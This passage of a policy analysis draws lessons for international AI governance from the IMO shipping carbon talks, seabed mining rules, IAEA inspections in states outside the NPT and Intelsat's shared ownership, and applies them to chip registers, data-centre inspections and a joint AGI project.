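The US delegation walked out of the April talks, and the committee approved the draft framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. In August, Rubio, Lutnick and two other members of Trump's cabinet (2025) objected in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries*. They called the framework "effectively a global carbon tax on Americans" and argued that it would favour China and exclude fuels in which American industry leads. They asked other members for support and warned that they would "not hesitate to retaliate" if this effort failed.

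By October the threats were much more specific. National Law Review's *The US Issues a Detailed Ultimatum Against International "Carbon Tax"* (2025) lists the measures that Washington was considering against countries that voted for the framework:

- investigating their shipping practices and perhaps closing American ports to ships registered there
- charging extra port fees on ships that they owned, operated or registered
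- restricting visas for their ships' crews
- imposing penalties through American government contracts
- placing sanctions on officials who sponsored "activist-driven" climate policies

The administration also threatened tariffs, according to E&E News. Most of these measures were unrelated to the carbon content of fuel. The United States used them to stop a climate agreement, although Nordhaus had proposed such penalties to make countries join one.

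### The October vote and what followed

The framework needed a two-thirds majority for adoption, but it never came to a vote. On 17 October 2025 Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning the session for a year, which needed only a simple majority. The trade publication Riviera reported that the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. Greece and Cyprus, which both own large fleets, abstained instead of voting with most of the EU.

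If five of the 57 had voted the other way, the session would have continued. But 49 votes out of 106 is well short of two-thirds, so the framework would probably have failed that week anyway. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond (2025) notes that support had weakened since April amid the American threats. It is unknown how many governments changed sides because of those threats. Oil exporters had opposed the framework from the start, and a government that wanted changes to the text could have voted for a delay without any pressure from Washington.

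China voted for the framework in April 2025 and still supported it in December 2026, along with the EU, Brazil and small-island states. China's support was not enough to protect the framework's other supporters from the other superpower.

In May 2026, members kept the framework as the basis for talks but agreed to consider alternatives. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net-Zero Framework* (2026) put the number of supporters at 55 to 59. The opponents included Liberia and Panama, which have two of the world's largest ship registries. In late November, most of the states that spoke in a working group still backed the original design, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026).

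The decisive meeting ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote. Members agreed on an outline for a new legal text instead of reconvening the adjourned session. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that talks in April 2027 will deal with this text, not the framework approved in 2025. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision, saying that forcing a result at the expense of unity would make later technical work harder.

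The outline replaces the two targets with a single one that splits in two at some later date, and it gives no figures for either. It also contains a proposal from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq to let companies that miss their targets invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that these investments might earn a return, so a shipowner could profit from missing a target. The rules would take effect in 2029 instead of 2027, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

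The IMO has therefore given up its agreed prices and targets and lost at least two years. It has kept its existing efficiency rules for ships, its goal of net-zero emissions by around 2050, and the United States as a participant. No ship pays an IMO carbon price, even those from countries that wanted one.

Ships calling at EU ports do pay for carbon, under the EU's own emissions market. Libnanews' *Maritimer Transport* (2026) explains that this market covers all emissions on voyages between two EU ports and half of those on voyages between an EU port and a non-EU port. The postponement in London did not affect this charge because it depends on EU law.

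The minimum tax survived partly for the same reason. The EU, Britain, Japan and others had already put it into national law when the United States threatened to retaliate, so the argument was about an exemption. The shipping price still needed one vote on a known date, so the United States could concentrate its threats on the governments voting.

### How the seabed rules changed to suit industrial states

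The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) treats the seabed beyond national waters as the common heritage of mankind. To mine there, a company needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority (ISA) and the sponsorship of a member state. The original rules also gave the ISA its own mining company, the Enterprise, and favoured developing countries in several other ways.

President Reagan refused to sign the convention because of the mining rules. Most industrial states did not ratify it either, and by 1994 it was about to take effect with hardly any of them as members. Negotiators at the UN then rewrote the rules in a separate agreement, which overrides the convention where the two conflict.

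| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners had to make theirs available to the Enterprise on request | The Enterprise buys it on the open market or gets it through joint ventures |
| Output | Annual limits, to protect countries that mine the same metals on land | No limits |
| Money for the Enterprise | Member states had to finance its first mine | No duty to finance it |
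| Voting | No guaranteed seat for the United States on the ISA's 36-member Council | A seat for the country with the largest economy in 1994, if it joins, and a veto for groups of major consumers and investors |
| Later changes | A review conference could eventually amend the mining rules for every member | That power no longer applies |

These changes met nearly all of Reagan's objections. Germany, Japan, France and Britain had all joined by 1997. The United States signed the agreement in 1994, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the convention.

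Ratification needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 if all 100 vote. Jesse Helms, who also fought the Chemical Weapons Convention, chaired the Foreign Relations Committee from 1995 and would not hold hearings. The committee approved the Law of the Sea Convention in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate never voted on it. In 2012, 34 Republican senators declared their opposition, exactly enough to block it.

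Opponents disliked giving an international body authority over American companies and a share of their revenue. They also argued that the United States had little to gain by joining because it already had the convention's navigation rights under customary law. The navy and several presidents disagreed, but the argument is hard to answer because it is partly true. The United States got much of what it wanted without joining, because other states had joined.

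The rewritten rules persuaded most industrial countries to join, and the ISA kept its sole power to license mining for its members, who now number 172. But developing countries permanently gave up the technology transfers, the output limits and a well-funded Enterprise, and the United States, the country they had most wanted to attract, still stayed out. The only concession that depended on US membership was the Council seat.

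An AI organisation could make more of its concessions work like that seat. For instance, if the founders were willing to give the United States a veto over new standards, they could write into the treaty that the veto begins on the day the country ratifies. Thirty-four determined senators could still block ratification, but the organisation would not then be stuck with a weaker treaty.

### How The Metals Company went around the authority

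The United States passed its own seabed mining law in 1980, as an interim measure while the UN talks continued. The law remained in force after the talks ended. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits under it, including for areas beyond any country's waters.

The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, was the first to use this route. It already had two subsidiaries with ISA contracts to explore for nodules, lumps of metal-rich rock, in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone of the Pacific. Nauru sponsors one and Tonga the other, and each contract covers about 75,000 square kilometres. The contracts date from 2011 or 2012, but companies still cannot mine commercially under the ISA, which has been drafting the necessary rules since 2014. Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority* notes that there is no timetable for finishing them.

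Only American citizens and companies can get a permit under the 1980 law, so The Metals Company applied through an American subsidiary. It did not have to move its headquarters or give up its ISA contracts. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the US ocean agency, NOAA, began letting companies apply for exploration and mining together in January 2026. The subsidiary filed a new application the next day, for about 65,000 square kilometres, up from 25,000. Part of that area is also covered by its sister companies' ISA contracts.

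NOAA has found that the application meets the law's formal requirements, but it has not yet issued a permit. According to The Metals Company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026), the agency expects to decide by mid-December 2026 whether to certify the application, after reading more than 1,600 public comments. Certification would confirm that the company has the money and technical ability to do the work. The company expects the permit before it starts commissioning its collection system at sea, planned for the last quarter of 2027.

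The ISA has had trouble responding. Its Council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations, and the two subsidiaries sued. On 18 July 2026 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ordered the ISA to follow due process, without deciding who was right. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the cases as the first of their kind to come before the chamber. The company now relies on the tribunal to protect its ISA contracts while its American subsidiary asks for permission to mine without the ISA.

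Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports that the ISA also extended a disputed exploration contract in July. Its members ended their annual meeting soon afterwards without agreeing on mining rules, but gave mining companies provisional observer status. Over 45 states want a moratorium instead, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026), so the delay is partly deliberate.

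The rules still bind the ISA's members, and its 31 exploration contracts still give companies a reason to stay. But three other companies have applied to the United States for exploration licences, and as many as nine are reportedly in talks with the administration. If The Metals Company starts mining while ISA contractors are still waiting for rules, more companies will probably follow.

The company would still need help from firms in member states. Its partner Allseas, which owns the ship that would collect the nodules, is based in Switzerland, an ISA member. Members could also refuse to buy the metal. An American permit doesn't protect the company from either problem, though so far no member has stopped the company.

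### What an AI organisation could protect

An exemption like the one in the minimum tax would do far more damage to an AI organisation than to the tax. The tax still covers many companies because American groups are only some of the world's multinationals. An AI treaty that exempted American labs would not cover most frontier AI development, and exempting Chinese labs too would leave out nearly all the rest.

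Rules about what happens on a member's own territory held up better in these cases. Low-tax countries may still tax American groups' local profits, and the EU still charges foreign ships for carbon. The equivalent for AI would be rules for data centres in member states and for models sold there. Larkspur, the imaginary superpower lab that would lose markets under a certification scheme, would have to follow these rules for that part of its business even if its government had an exemption for everything else.

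Such rules can still provoke retaliation. Canada had a tax on the revenue that large digital companies earned from Canadian users. Trump broke off trade talks over it on 27 June 2025, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. The EU can probably withstand more pressure than Canada, because it trades less with the United States in proportion to its economy. A middle power that regulated American labs on its own would be in Canada's position.

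The shipping vote suggests that a group of states may be nearly as vulnerable if a superpower can threaten them one at a time. In the earlier example with ten states, nine members penalise one superpower, and each is 2.3 better off than if it left. The superpower threatens one member with a loss of 2.4 unless it leaves, so that member leaves. Each of the remaining eight is now only 1.7 better off staying, so threatening a loss of 1.8 makes another leave. Threats of 1.2 and then 0.6 drive out two more. With five members left, each would be 0.1 better off leaving even without a threat, so one more leaves and the coalition is back to four members.

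The superpower needed to threaten losses of only 6 in total, and if everyone believed the threats, it never had to carry them out. To threaten all nine members with a loss of 2.4 at once, it would have had to be ready to inflict 21.6. Members could better protect themselves against being threatened one at a time by promising to compensate whichever of them the superpower singled out. In the example, the other eight could cover the first threat by paying 0.3 each, much less than the 2.3 they each gain from staying in. They would need to arrange this beforehand, since the superpower might next threaten a state that had just paid.

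Getting rules into national law early would also help. If an AI treaty takes effect only after a single vote or once enough states have ratified it, opponents know when and where to apply pressure. Members could instead adopt the same safety standards in their own laws over a year or two and sign the treaty afterwards. Washington would then have to get existing laws repealed. It might still win an exemption, but as with the minimum tax, the rules would probably survive for other countries' labs.

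These laws would give labs in member states a reason to leave. Suppose a French lab spends $1 billion a year more than its American competitors on testing and delays, and could move its training to the United States for $2 billion. It would recover the cost in two years. The lab might not have to build anything, since most of the world's AI compute is already in the United States. It could set up an American subsidiary and rent chips, much as The Metals Company used a subsidiary to apply for its permit.

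Whether the French lab gains by moving depends on what the rules apply to. If they cover only labs with headquarters in member states, it can escape them by changing its legal home. An exemption for American-owned labs would also let it escape, because any lab could qualify by setting up an American parent company. If members instead apply the rules to every model sold in their markets, the lab would gain nothing on its European sales by moving, though it would still gain on its American sales and on any systems it kept for its own use.

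Members would have more control if both superpowers joined and a lab moved to a smaller state outside. That state would have to import nearly all its chips, and members could refuse to supply them. They have no such leverage over the United States. They would have some over China if it stayed outside, but less than over a smaller state, because China makes some of its own chips and could retaliate by withholding rare earths, which manufacturers worldwide need and which it restricted in 2025.

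## Nuclear inspections in states outside the treaty

A government that refuses to join an AI organisation might still let the organisation's inspectors into some data centres. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, has for decades inspected some sites in countries that never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Under that treaty, every member except five recognised nuclear powers gives up nuclear arms.

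### Joining the agency without joining the treaty

The IAEA is older than the NPT, and states join the two separately. India, Pakistan and Israel have belonged to the IAEA since 1957 but have never joined the NPT. France stayed outside the treaty until 1992, yet a Frenchman, Bertrand Goldschmidt, chaired the agency's board in 1980.

A state accepts inspections through a further agreement with the IAEA. The agency's *Safeguards agreements* describes three kinds of these agreements ("safeguards" are the inspections and related record-keeping).

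| Agreement | States | What it covers | Who chooses the sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | 182 in May 2023, nearly all of them treaty members without nuclear weapons | All nuclear material in the country | Nobody, since the state must declare everything |
| Voluntary offer | United States, Russia, Britain, France, China | Nuclear material at selected civilian sites | The state writes a list and the agency picks from it |
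| Item-specific | India, Pakistan, Israel | Named sites, materials and equipment | The state, or a supplier that makes inspection a condition of sale |

Item-specific agreements follow rules that the agency drew up in 1965, before the treaty existed. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces these rules. Findings under these agreements cover only the items inspected. For 2024 the agency concluded that the items it had inspected in India, Israel and Pakistan remained in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. This does not rule out that all three countries were building bombs elsewhere. An AI agency that inspected one data centre could likewise draw conclusions only about that data centre.

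### Why the United States invited inspectors

The draft NPT required inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected that this would put their companies at a disadvantage, because inspectors would disrupt their plants and might learn their trade secrets while American competitors carried on undisturbed (State Department history of the American offer, in the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*). West Germany also feared that communist countries would use the inspections to spy. Fisher's March 1967 *Memorandum From the Acting Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* passed on a draft for the president, which suggested that offering to open American civilian plants to inspection would calm some of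 these fears.

On 2 December 1967, President Johnson offered to open all American nuclear activities to international inspection except "those with direct national security significance", a phrase Carter (1978) later quoted to the Senate in *International Atomic Energy Agency Message to the Senate Transmitting an Agreement*. Britain made a similar offer two days later. According to the State Department's history, the two offers were instrumental in getting key industrial countries to accept the treaty. West Germany and Japan said publicly that the offers mattered.

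The offer was meant to put the same burden on American companies as on their competitors. It could not have stopped the United States from making weapons, which the treaty allowed anyway. Goldschmidt, in *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, considered it mainly a psychological gesture and compared the two governments to a traveller who may choose which suitcases the customs officers open. The Soviet Union said it would never do the same, but it made a more limited offer in the 1980s.

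### What the inspectors got to see

The American agreement took effect in December 1980. The United States alone decides which sites to list as eligible for inspection, and the IAEA alone decides which of those to inspect. The United States can remove a site from the list if it becomes relevant to national security, and can move nuclear material from a listed site to an unlisted one.

The first list had more than 200 sites. Inspecting every eligible site in the United States and Britain would have doubled the agency's safeguards budget. Australia therefore proposed full inspections only at sites that had advanced designs or were commercially sensitive, the ones foreign competitors cared about. In 1981 the agency chose two power reactors and a fuel factory, and for some years it switched to different sites about every two years. From 1983 to 1985 its inspectors also made unannounced visits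 to the machine halls of a new uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio.

By the mid-2010s the list had grown to about 300 sites. The IAEA had carried out more than 700 inspections at about 20 of them, according to *IAEA Domestic Inspections in the US*. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, reported in *Implementing IAEA Safeguards* in December 2020 that the IAEA had selected no NRC-licensed plants for inspection since 2010.

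Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) attributes the limited inspection of nuclear-armed states to the cost and to the small benefit of watching a few more civilian sites in a country that already has the bomb. In 1996 an American laboratory estimated that inspecting all the nuclear material at about 875 locations in eight of these states would take 35,000 person-days a year, when the International Atomic Energy Agency was using 8,200 for all its work. For years the agency's policy was to add inspections in these states only if the inspections had a specific benefit or a member paid for them.

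Some inspections happened because a seller or customer insisted. Russia required them at one of the two enrichment plants it supplied to China, and some customers required them for plutonium in France and Britain. States that sell AI chips could also require inspections as a condition of sale.

Inspections would be much more useful for AI. Inspecting an American power reactor reveals little about American bombs, but a frontier lab's civilian data centre may be where someone builds a dangerous system. There are also far fewer sites to inspect, since only a handful of companies can afford frontier training.

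### How France and China joined

France refused to negotiate or sign the NPT because the treaty restricted only countries that had no nuclear weapons. China denounced it as a superpower plot to keep a nuclear monopoly. Yet joining would have required very little of either. Both had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so the treaty would have classed them as nuclear-weapon states and let them keep their weapons. France promised in 1968 to behave exactly as if it had signed.

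France and China both accepted some inspections before they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France's voluntary offer of inspections took effect in 1981. China joined the IAEA in 1984 and had its own inspection agreement by 1989. In June 1991 France announced that it would join the treaty, which would leave China as the only one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states outside it. China announced that August that it would join too. China acceded in March 1992 and France in August 1992.

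The inspections probably made joining the treaty easier for France and China, since neither had to admit foreign inspectors for the first time. But politics seems to have mattered more. The Cold War had ended, inspectors in Iraq were uncovering a secret weapons programme, and China wanted to escape its isolation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. An AI organisation could do the same by letting a superpower start with a few inspected sites and keeping membership open to it. It should not expect quick results, because France and China took 24 years to join a treaty that required almost no concessions from them.

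### What India got and what it gave

India could not join the treaty as a nuclear-weapon state because it first exploded a nuclear device in 1974, seven years too late to qualify. The device used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear sales. From 1992 the group generally required any buyer outside the five recognised nuclear powers to open all its nuclear activities to inspection. India refused, so it had great difficulty buying foreign reactors and uranium.

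In July 2005 India and the United States agreed on a way around the rule. India would separate its civilian nuclear sites from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspectors. President Bush would ask Congress and the suppliers for an exception. The plan that followed in 2006 put 14 of a possible 22 power reactors under inspection, according to the Congressional Research Service. Six of these were already due for inspection because they had foreign suppliers, so the plan added eight. The other eight power reactors stayed closed to inspectors, as did India's fast breeder programme and its weapons sites.

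The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008), agreed on 6 September, lets members sell India nuclear goods for peaceful use in inspected civilian facilities. It notes several Indian commitments, including a continued halt to nuclear tests, stricter export controls, and a promise not to spread the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. India also agreed to an additional protocol for its civilian sites, which gives the International Atomic Energy Agency more information and access.

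The *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009) lets India decide which of its nuclear sites to open to inspection, "on the basis of its sole determination". The IAEA must not interfere with anything that India develops independently of the agreement. India describes access to foreign fuel as an essential basis of its consent, and says it may take unspecified "corrective measures" if supplies stop. India has added sites in stages, and the IAEA published the most recent addition in January 2023.

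The terms are stricter than the American ones in one respect. The agreement aims to prevent India from ever withdrawing inspected material from civilian use. If India moves inspected material to an unlisted site, that site becomes subject to inspection while the material is there.

### Did the deal reward staying out?

Reaching Critical Will's *History of the NPT 1975-1995* records that in the 1970s several members without nuclear weapons objected that states outside the treaty could import nuclear goods without opening all their peaceful nuclear activities to inspection. The suppliers' 1992 rule largely removed this advantage, but in 2008 the suppliers restored it for India.

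The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the Nuclear Suppliers Group's decision on India "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". WILPF, a women's peace organisation, said the decision broke the treaty and that Washington had put strong pressure on six governments that opposed it. Critics also argued that imported uranium would free India's own supply for bombs. India's prime minister welcomed the end of decades of isolation and presented the decision as recognition of India's good record on not spreading nuclear technology (Singh (2008), *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

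The critics are right that India got a reward that other countries had to give up nuclear weapons to receive. Inspectors gained access to eight more reactors, but they can learn little about India's weapons from these while eight others stay closed. Still, India waited 34 years after its first test for the deal, and got it because the United States wanted India as a partner. Pakistan asked for a similar deal and did not get one. A small country would be unwise to stay out of an AI treaty in the hope of such a deal, but a superpower could reasonably expect one.

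### Chips in return for inspection

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes using access to AI chips much as the nuclear suppliers use access to uranium. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether labs met them, and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that did not comply with the agency's standards. Unlike Trager and colleagues' organisation, Belfield's agency would monitor the labs and data centres themselves, and might eventually inspect them.

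The chip agreement would start with a register that tracks each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin. Auditors would then make random checks for missing chips. Features in later chips could help to verify their location, because the time a chip takes to answer a signal limits how far away it can be. These chips might also need a regularly renewed digital certificate to keep working. A state that lost its supply would soon fall behind because chips improve quickly.

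Belfield wants the inspections to be light. The agency would begin by comparing labs' published promises with independent findings, then try remote monitoring that does not reveal what a chip is computing. Visits would come last, and inspectors might only check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. He is cautious because American drug companies, fearing for their trade secrets, lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons.

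Part of the plan is out of date. Belfield wrote in 2024 that chip smuggling was relatively small in scale, but Epoch AI's later estimate suggests otherwise. A register would not address the smuggled chips already in China.

Belfield also expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, because of US-Chinese rivalry, China's objections to export controls and Western fears of espionage. But he says the chip agreement would give China a way to buy advanced chips again if inspectors could verify its assurances. China would then need something like India's position, with inspections but no membership. The plan offers much less if the United States does not join.

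Members could also choose a softer rule than Belfield's, which would judge the whole importing country, as the suppliers' 1992 rule does. The NPT itself only requires inspection of the exported goods and the nuclear material that comes from using them. Under an AI version of the NPT rule, members would sell chips to a non-member for use in named, inspected data centres, which is roughly the arrangement India got for uranium.

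### An agreement for one data centre

Suppose Larkspur, an imaginary lab in a superpower that has refused to join the organisation, trains its models in a data centre with 100,000 chips. Its government agrees to inspections only at this site.

Larkspur cannot give that consent alone, because its government controls which foreign officials enter the country and may forbid the lab to share technical secrets. If Larkspur rents its chips, the company that owns them must also cooperate. The agency's governing board would approve the agreement, as the IAEA's board does. Some American labs now invite evaluators on the labs' own terms, which requires fewer signatures but involves no promise from a government.

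The American nuclear agreement provides most of the procedure. Once the agency selected the site, the government would have 45 days to describe its design. Inspectors would give their names in advance, and national officials would go with them. The inspectors could read the most sensitive documents on the premises but could not take copies away. The agency would have to protect any secrets they learned.

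The inspectors would count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the register. They would check the devices that record how heavily the chips are working and how they are connected, and compare those records with Larkspur's list of large training runs. They could also see the results of agreed safety tests. They would not have access to the model's weights, the training data, the code, customers' conversations or any other data centre in the country.

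Inspectors would not have to open every machine. If Larkspur had disabled the monitoring on 1,000 of the 100,000 chips, or 1%, the chance of missing all of them in a random sample of 300 would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If Larkspur had disabled only 100, the same sample would have about a 26% chance. The sample has to be spread across the whole building, because Larkspur could keep the altered chips together in a few racks.

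Missing a small number of chips would matter less than it seems. A thousand H100s running at full speed would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty, and more than three years to reach 10²⁶, the level at which Belfield says governments have begun to require extra scrutiny. A hundred would take ten times as long in each case. Random checks therefore suit a high limit much better than a low one.

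The government would also want to be able to end inspections. If it had the American right to remove a site from the list, it could end them just before Larkspur began a forbidden training run. Chip-exporting states could instead insist on India's terms, so that inspections would cover any chips they had sold, wherever the government moved them. Belfield's renewable certificates would help enforce this, because exporters could stop renewing them if inspectors lost access.

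### What each superpower would gain

China might accept such an agreement to get foreign chips, but the critics' point about Indian uranium would apply. Suppose China makes 100 units of computing power a year and its civilian companies use 60, leaving 40 for closed military work. If it can import 60 units for inspected civilian data centres, it can use all 100 of its own for closed ones. China's closed programme would grow to two and a half times its size, and the inspectors might find nothing wrong. Exporters could reduce this effect by requiring China to list all its large civilian data centres, including those with Chinese chips, before selling it any chips.

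The United States has little need for such a deal, since it already has the chips. President Johnson opened American plants because he wanted other countries to sign a treaty, and the present government is not asking anyone to sign a treaty on frontier AI. The complaint he answered may well return, however, because if France accepts inspections, French labs will object that their American competitors have none. Opening even a few advanced American data centres to inspectors would help with that objection, whether the government made the offer or allowed the labs to make it themselves. It would also let inspectors practise at a kind of site that hardly exists in the middle powers.

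### Copied models and shared chips

The nuclear comparison works less well once Larkspur has finished training a model. A kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place, so inspectors can compare what enters a site with what leaves it. Larkspur can copy a model to a closed military data centre and still have every chip and every file where the inspectors expect them. Under a rule like India's, the military site would have to open to inspection because it was using something from an inspected site. No superpower is likely to accept that, and inspectors would have trouble detecting the copy.

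Belfield agrees with critics that a finished AI model is only software, but replies that training is not. He expects that by 2030 a frontier training run could use tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of electricity, enough for a city of a million people. This is a good reply if the agreement limits training. Inspectors could confirm that Larkspur had trained nothing above the limit at that site, but not where its models went afterwards. Belfield also accepts that his plan would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, reduced the need for huge clusters.

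Separating civilian from military work would also be harder with AI. India's separation plan, published by Outlook India, described its military programme as "embedded in a larger undifferentiated programme", and India took years to decide which sites to list. Converting a power reactor to weapons production takes time, but the same chips in a data centre can answer customers' questions in the morning and analyse military targets in the afternoon. If an AI agreement excluded everything with "direct national security significance", a government could close almost any large data centre to inspectors by giving it some defence work.

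Larkspur could put military work in a separate building with its own power and network connections. That would be expensive at an existing site but fairly easy to plan for a new one. Alternatively, inspectors could ignore what a training run was for and count only the computing it used, so that military and commercial runs faced the same limit. A government that disliked this could move its military training to a site not on the list. Inspectors could not enter that site, but if it drew gigawatts of power, they could probably find it on satellite images and estimate how much computing power the agreement did not cover.

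## Shares in a joint AI project, and the satellite precedent

A government that has all the chips it needs gains little by letting inspectors into a few data centres. A joint project could offer it part ownership instead, with a share of the profits and perhaps votes. The best precedent is Intelsat, founded in 1964 on American initiative to build and run a worldwide system of communications satellites. It began with the United States and its allies, sold service to outsiders, and eventually admitted both China and the Soviet Union.

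### How Intelsat divided ownership and votes

The United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built the system alone. In 1962 Congress authorised a private company, COMSAT, to represent the country, and in June 1964 the company raised about $196 million by selling shares. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) finds that allies put no substantial pressure on Washington to share the system. Washington wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, which the telephone company AT&T seemed unlikely to serve if it built its own system. Washington also needed other countries to build or allow ground stations.

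Under the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1964), each country's share of the cost was also its share of the satellites and of the votes. Negotiators based the shares on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States received 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and 15 smaller investors the rest. The system was expected to cost $200 million, of which the United States owed $122 million and Britain $16.8 million.

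Later members could take no more than 17% between them, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall only to

61% × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 50.6%

so the United States kept a majority. (Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1%, but the treaty's annex has 61.0%, and 60.1% would have allowed the American share to fall just below half.)

The United States could settle ordinary questions alone. For fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, charges and the choice of satellite, it needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 points between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If a decision on a budget item, contract or launch was delayed for 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points, so the Europeans could no longer block it.

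### How the United States gave up its majority

The allies accepted these terms partly because the 1964 agreement promised a permanent successor, open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) took effect on 12 February 1973 and based each member's investment share on its actual use of the satellites, with a small minimum.

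No country could now cast more than 40% of the votes on the board that ran the system, however much it used the system. Important decisions needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their voting weight. Even with its full 40%, the United States could block a decision only if at least three other governors sided with it. By 1979, COMSAT had handed management of the system to Intelsat's own staff.

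As other countries used the satellites more, the American share of ownership fell. COMSAT's *Form 10-K* (1994) puts it at 21.9% in March 1992 and 20.2% in March 1994, when Intelsat had 131 members and the United States was still the largest owner.

The United States therefore gave up control, as it had promised. But it had expected to lose influence anyway, since everyone involved thought its technical lead would shrink. According to Forethought, American negotiators knowingly traded later influence for speed and early control. A country whose lead in AI was growing would have much less reason to make that trade.

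### Service for countries that stayed out

A state did not have to join Intelsat to use it. The permanent agreement set the same charge for every user of a given type of service, and the board could sell to telephone companies outside the member states. Article VIII let users who owned no share submit complaints.

Non-members had no vote and earned no return on investment. COMSAT reports that charges gave owners a pre-tax return of 16% to 18% on capital that others used. Owners' equity was about $1.69 billion at the end of 1993. A non-member with 1% of the traffic was therefore paying the owners roughly $3 million a year for the use of their capital, which was a small price for a large country to pay for staying out.

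China used the system before it joined. During President Nixon's visit in February 1972, temporary antennas in Beijing and Shanghai sent television pictures to an Intelsat satellite, according to COMSAT's history of its first ten years. Taiwan was then a member as the Republic of China. It withdrew in December 1976, and the People's Republic joined on 16 August 1977 and declared Taiwan's earlier signatures void, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*. The timing suggests that Taiwan's membership was a bigger obstacle than the price of a share.

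The Soviet Union set up Intersputnik, a rival to Intelsat, in November 1971, more than four years after announcing it. The CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972) reports that it had nine members in May 1972, all communist, against Intelsat's 83. Intelsat had seven working satellites, while the Soviet Union was still testing a prototype for Intersputnik. Intersputnik survived, and Satellite Today's *Azerbaijan Joins Intersputnik* (2004) reports that it had grown to 25 members. Some countries belonged to both. Azerbaijan had been in Intelsat since 1992, and Nicaragua was an Intelsat member when it joined Intersputnik in the 1980s.

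In 1985 the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on using Intelsat's network as a customer, without owning a share, and it sent observers to meetings, according to *Soviet Space Cooperation*. Intelsat's officials expected it to join soon. Membership would have given it one vote in the assembly of governments and a return on whatever it invested. It did not join until May 1991, seven months before it dissolved.

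Intelsat is good evidence that a leading state can share ownership with its allies and later admit a rival, but weak evidence that a rival will join to get shares. The Soviet Union could have joined from 1964 but stayed out for 27 years, during which it could buy the service without joining.

### Forethought's plan for artificial general intelligence

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the Intelsat model to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The paper defines AGI as AI that could do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than the people who do it now. This is a higher bar than matching humans across most tasks, which is how some people define AGI.

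The project would have nine founders. Five are the "Five Eyes", English-speaking countries that already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The others are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other states and large companies could join by buying equity and accepting the rules.

| Position | Equity | Main duty | Main benefits |
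|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invest; no frontier training outside the project | Profits, votes, half of the project's data centres |
| Eight other founders | 15% in total | The same | Profits, votes, the other half of the data centres |
| Later members | Up to 23%, sold in stages | The same | Profits, right to buy advanced chips, votes for states but not companies |
| Non-members in good standing | 10% in total | No frontier training without permission; no cyberattacks or other aggression against members | Profits, access to some models, AI trade, a promise to respect their sovereignty |
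| Other non-members | None | None | None, and members cut them out of AI trade |

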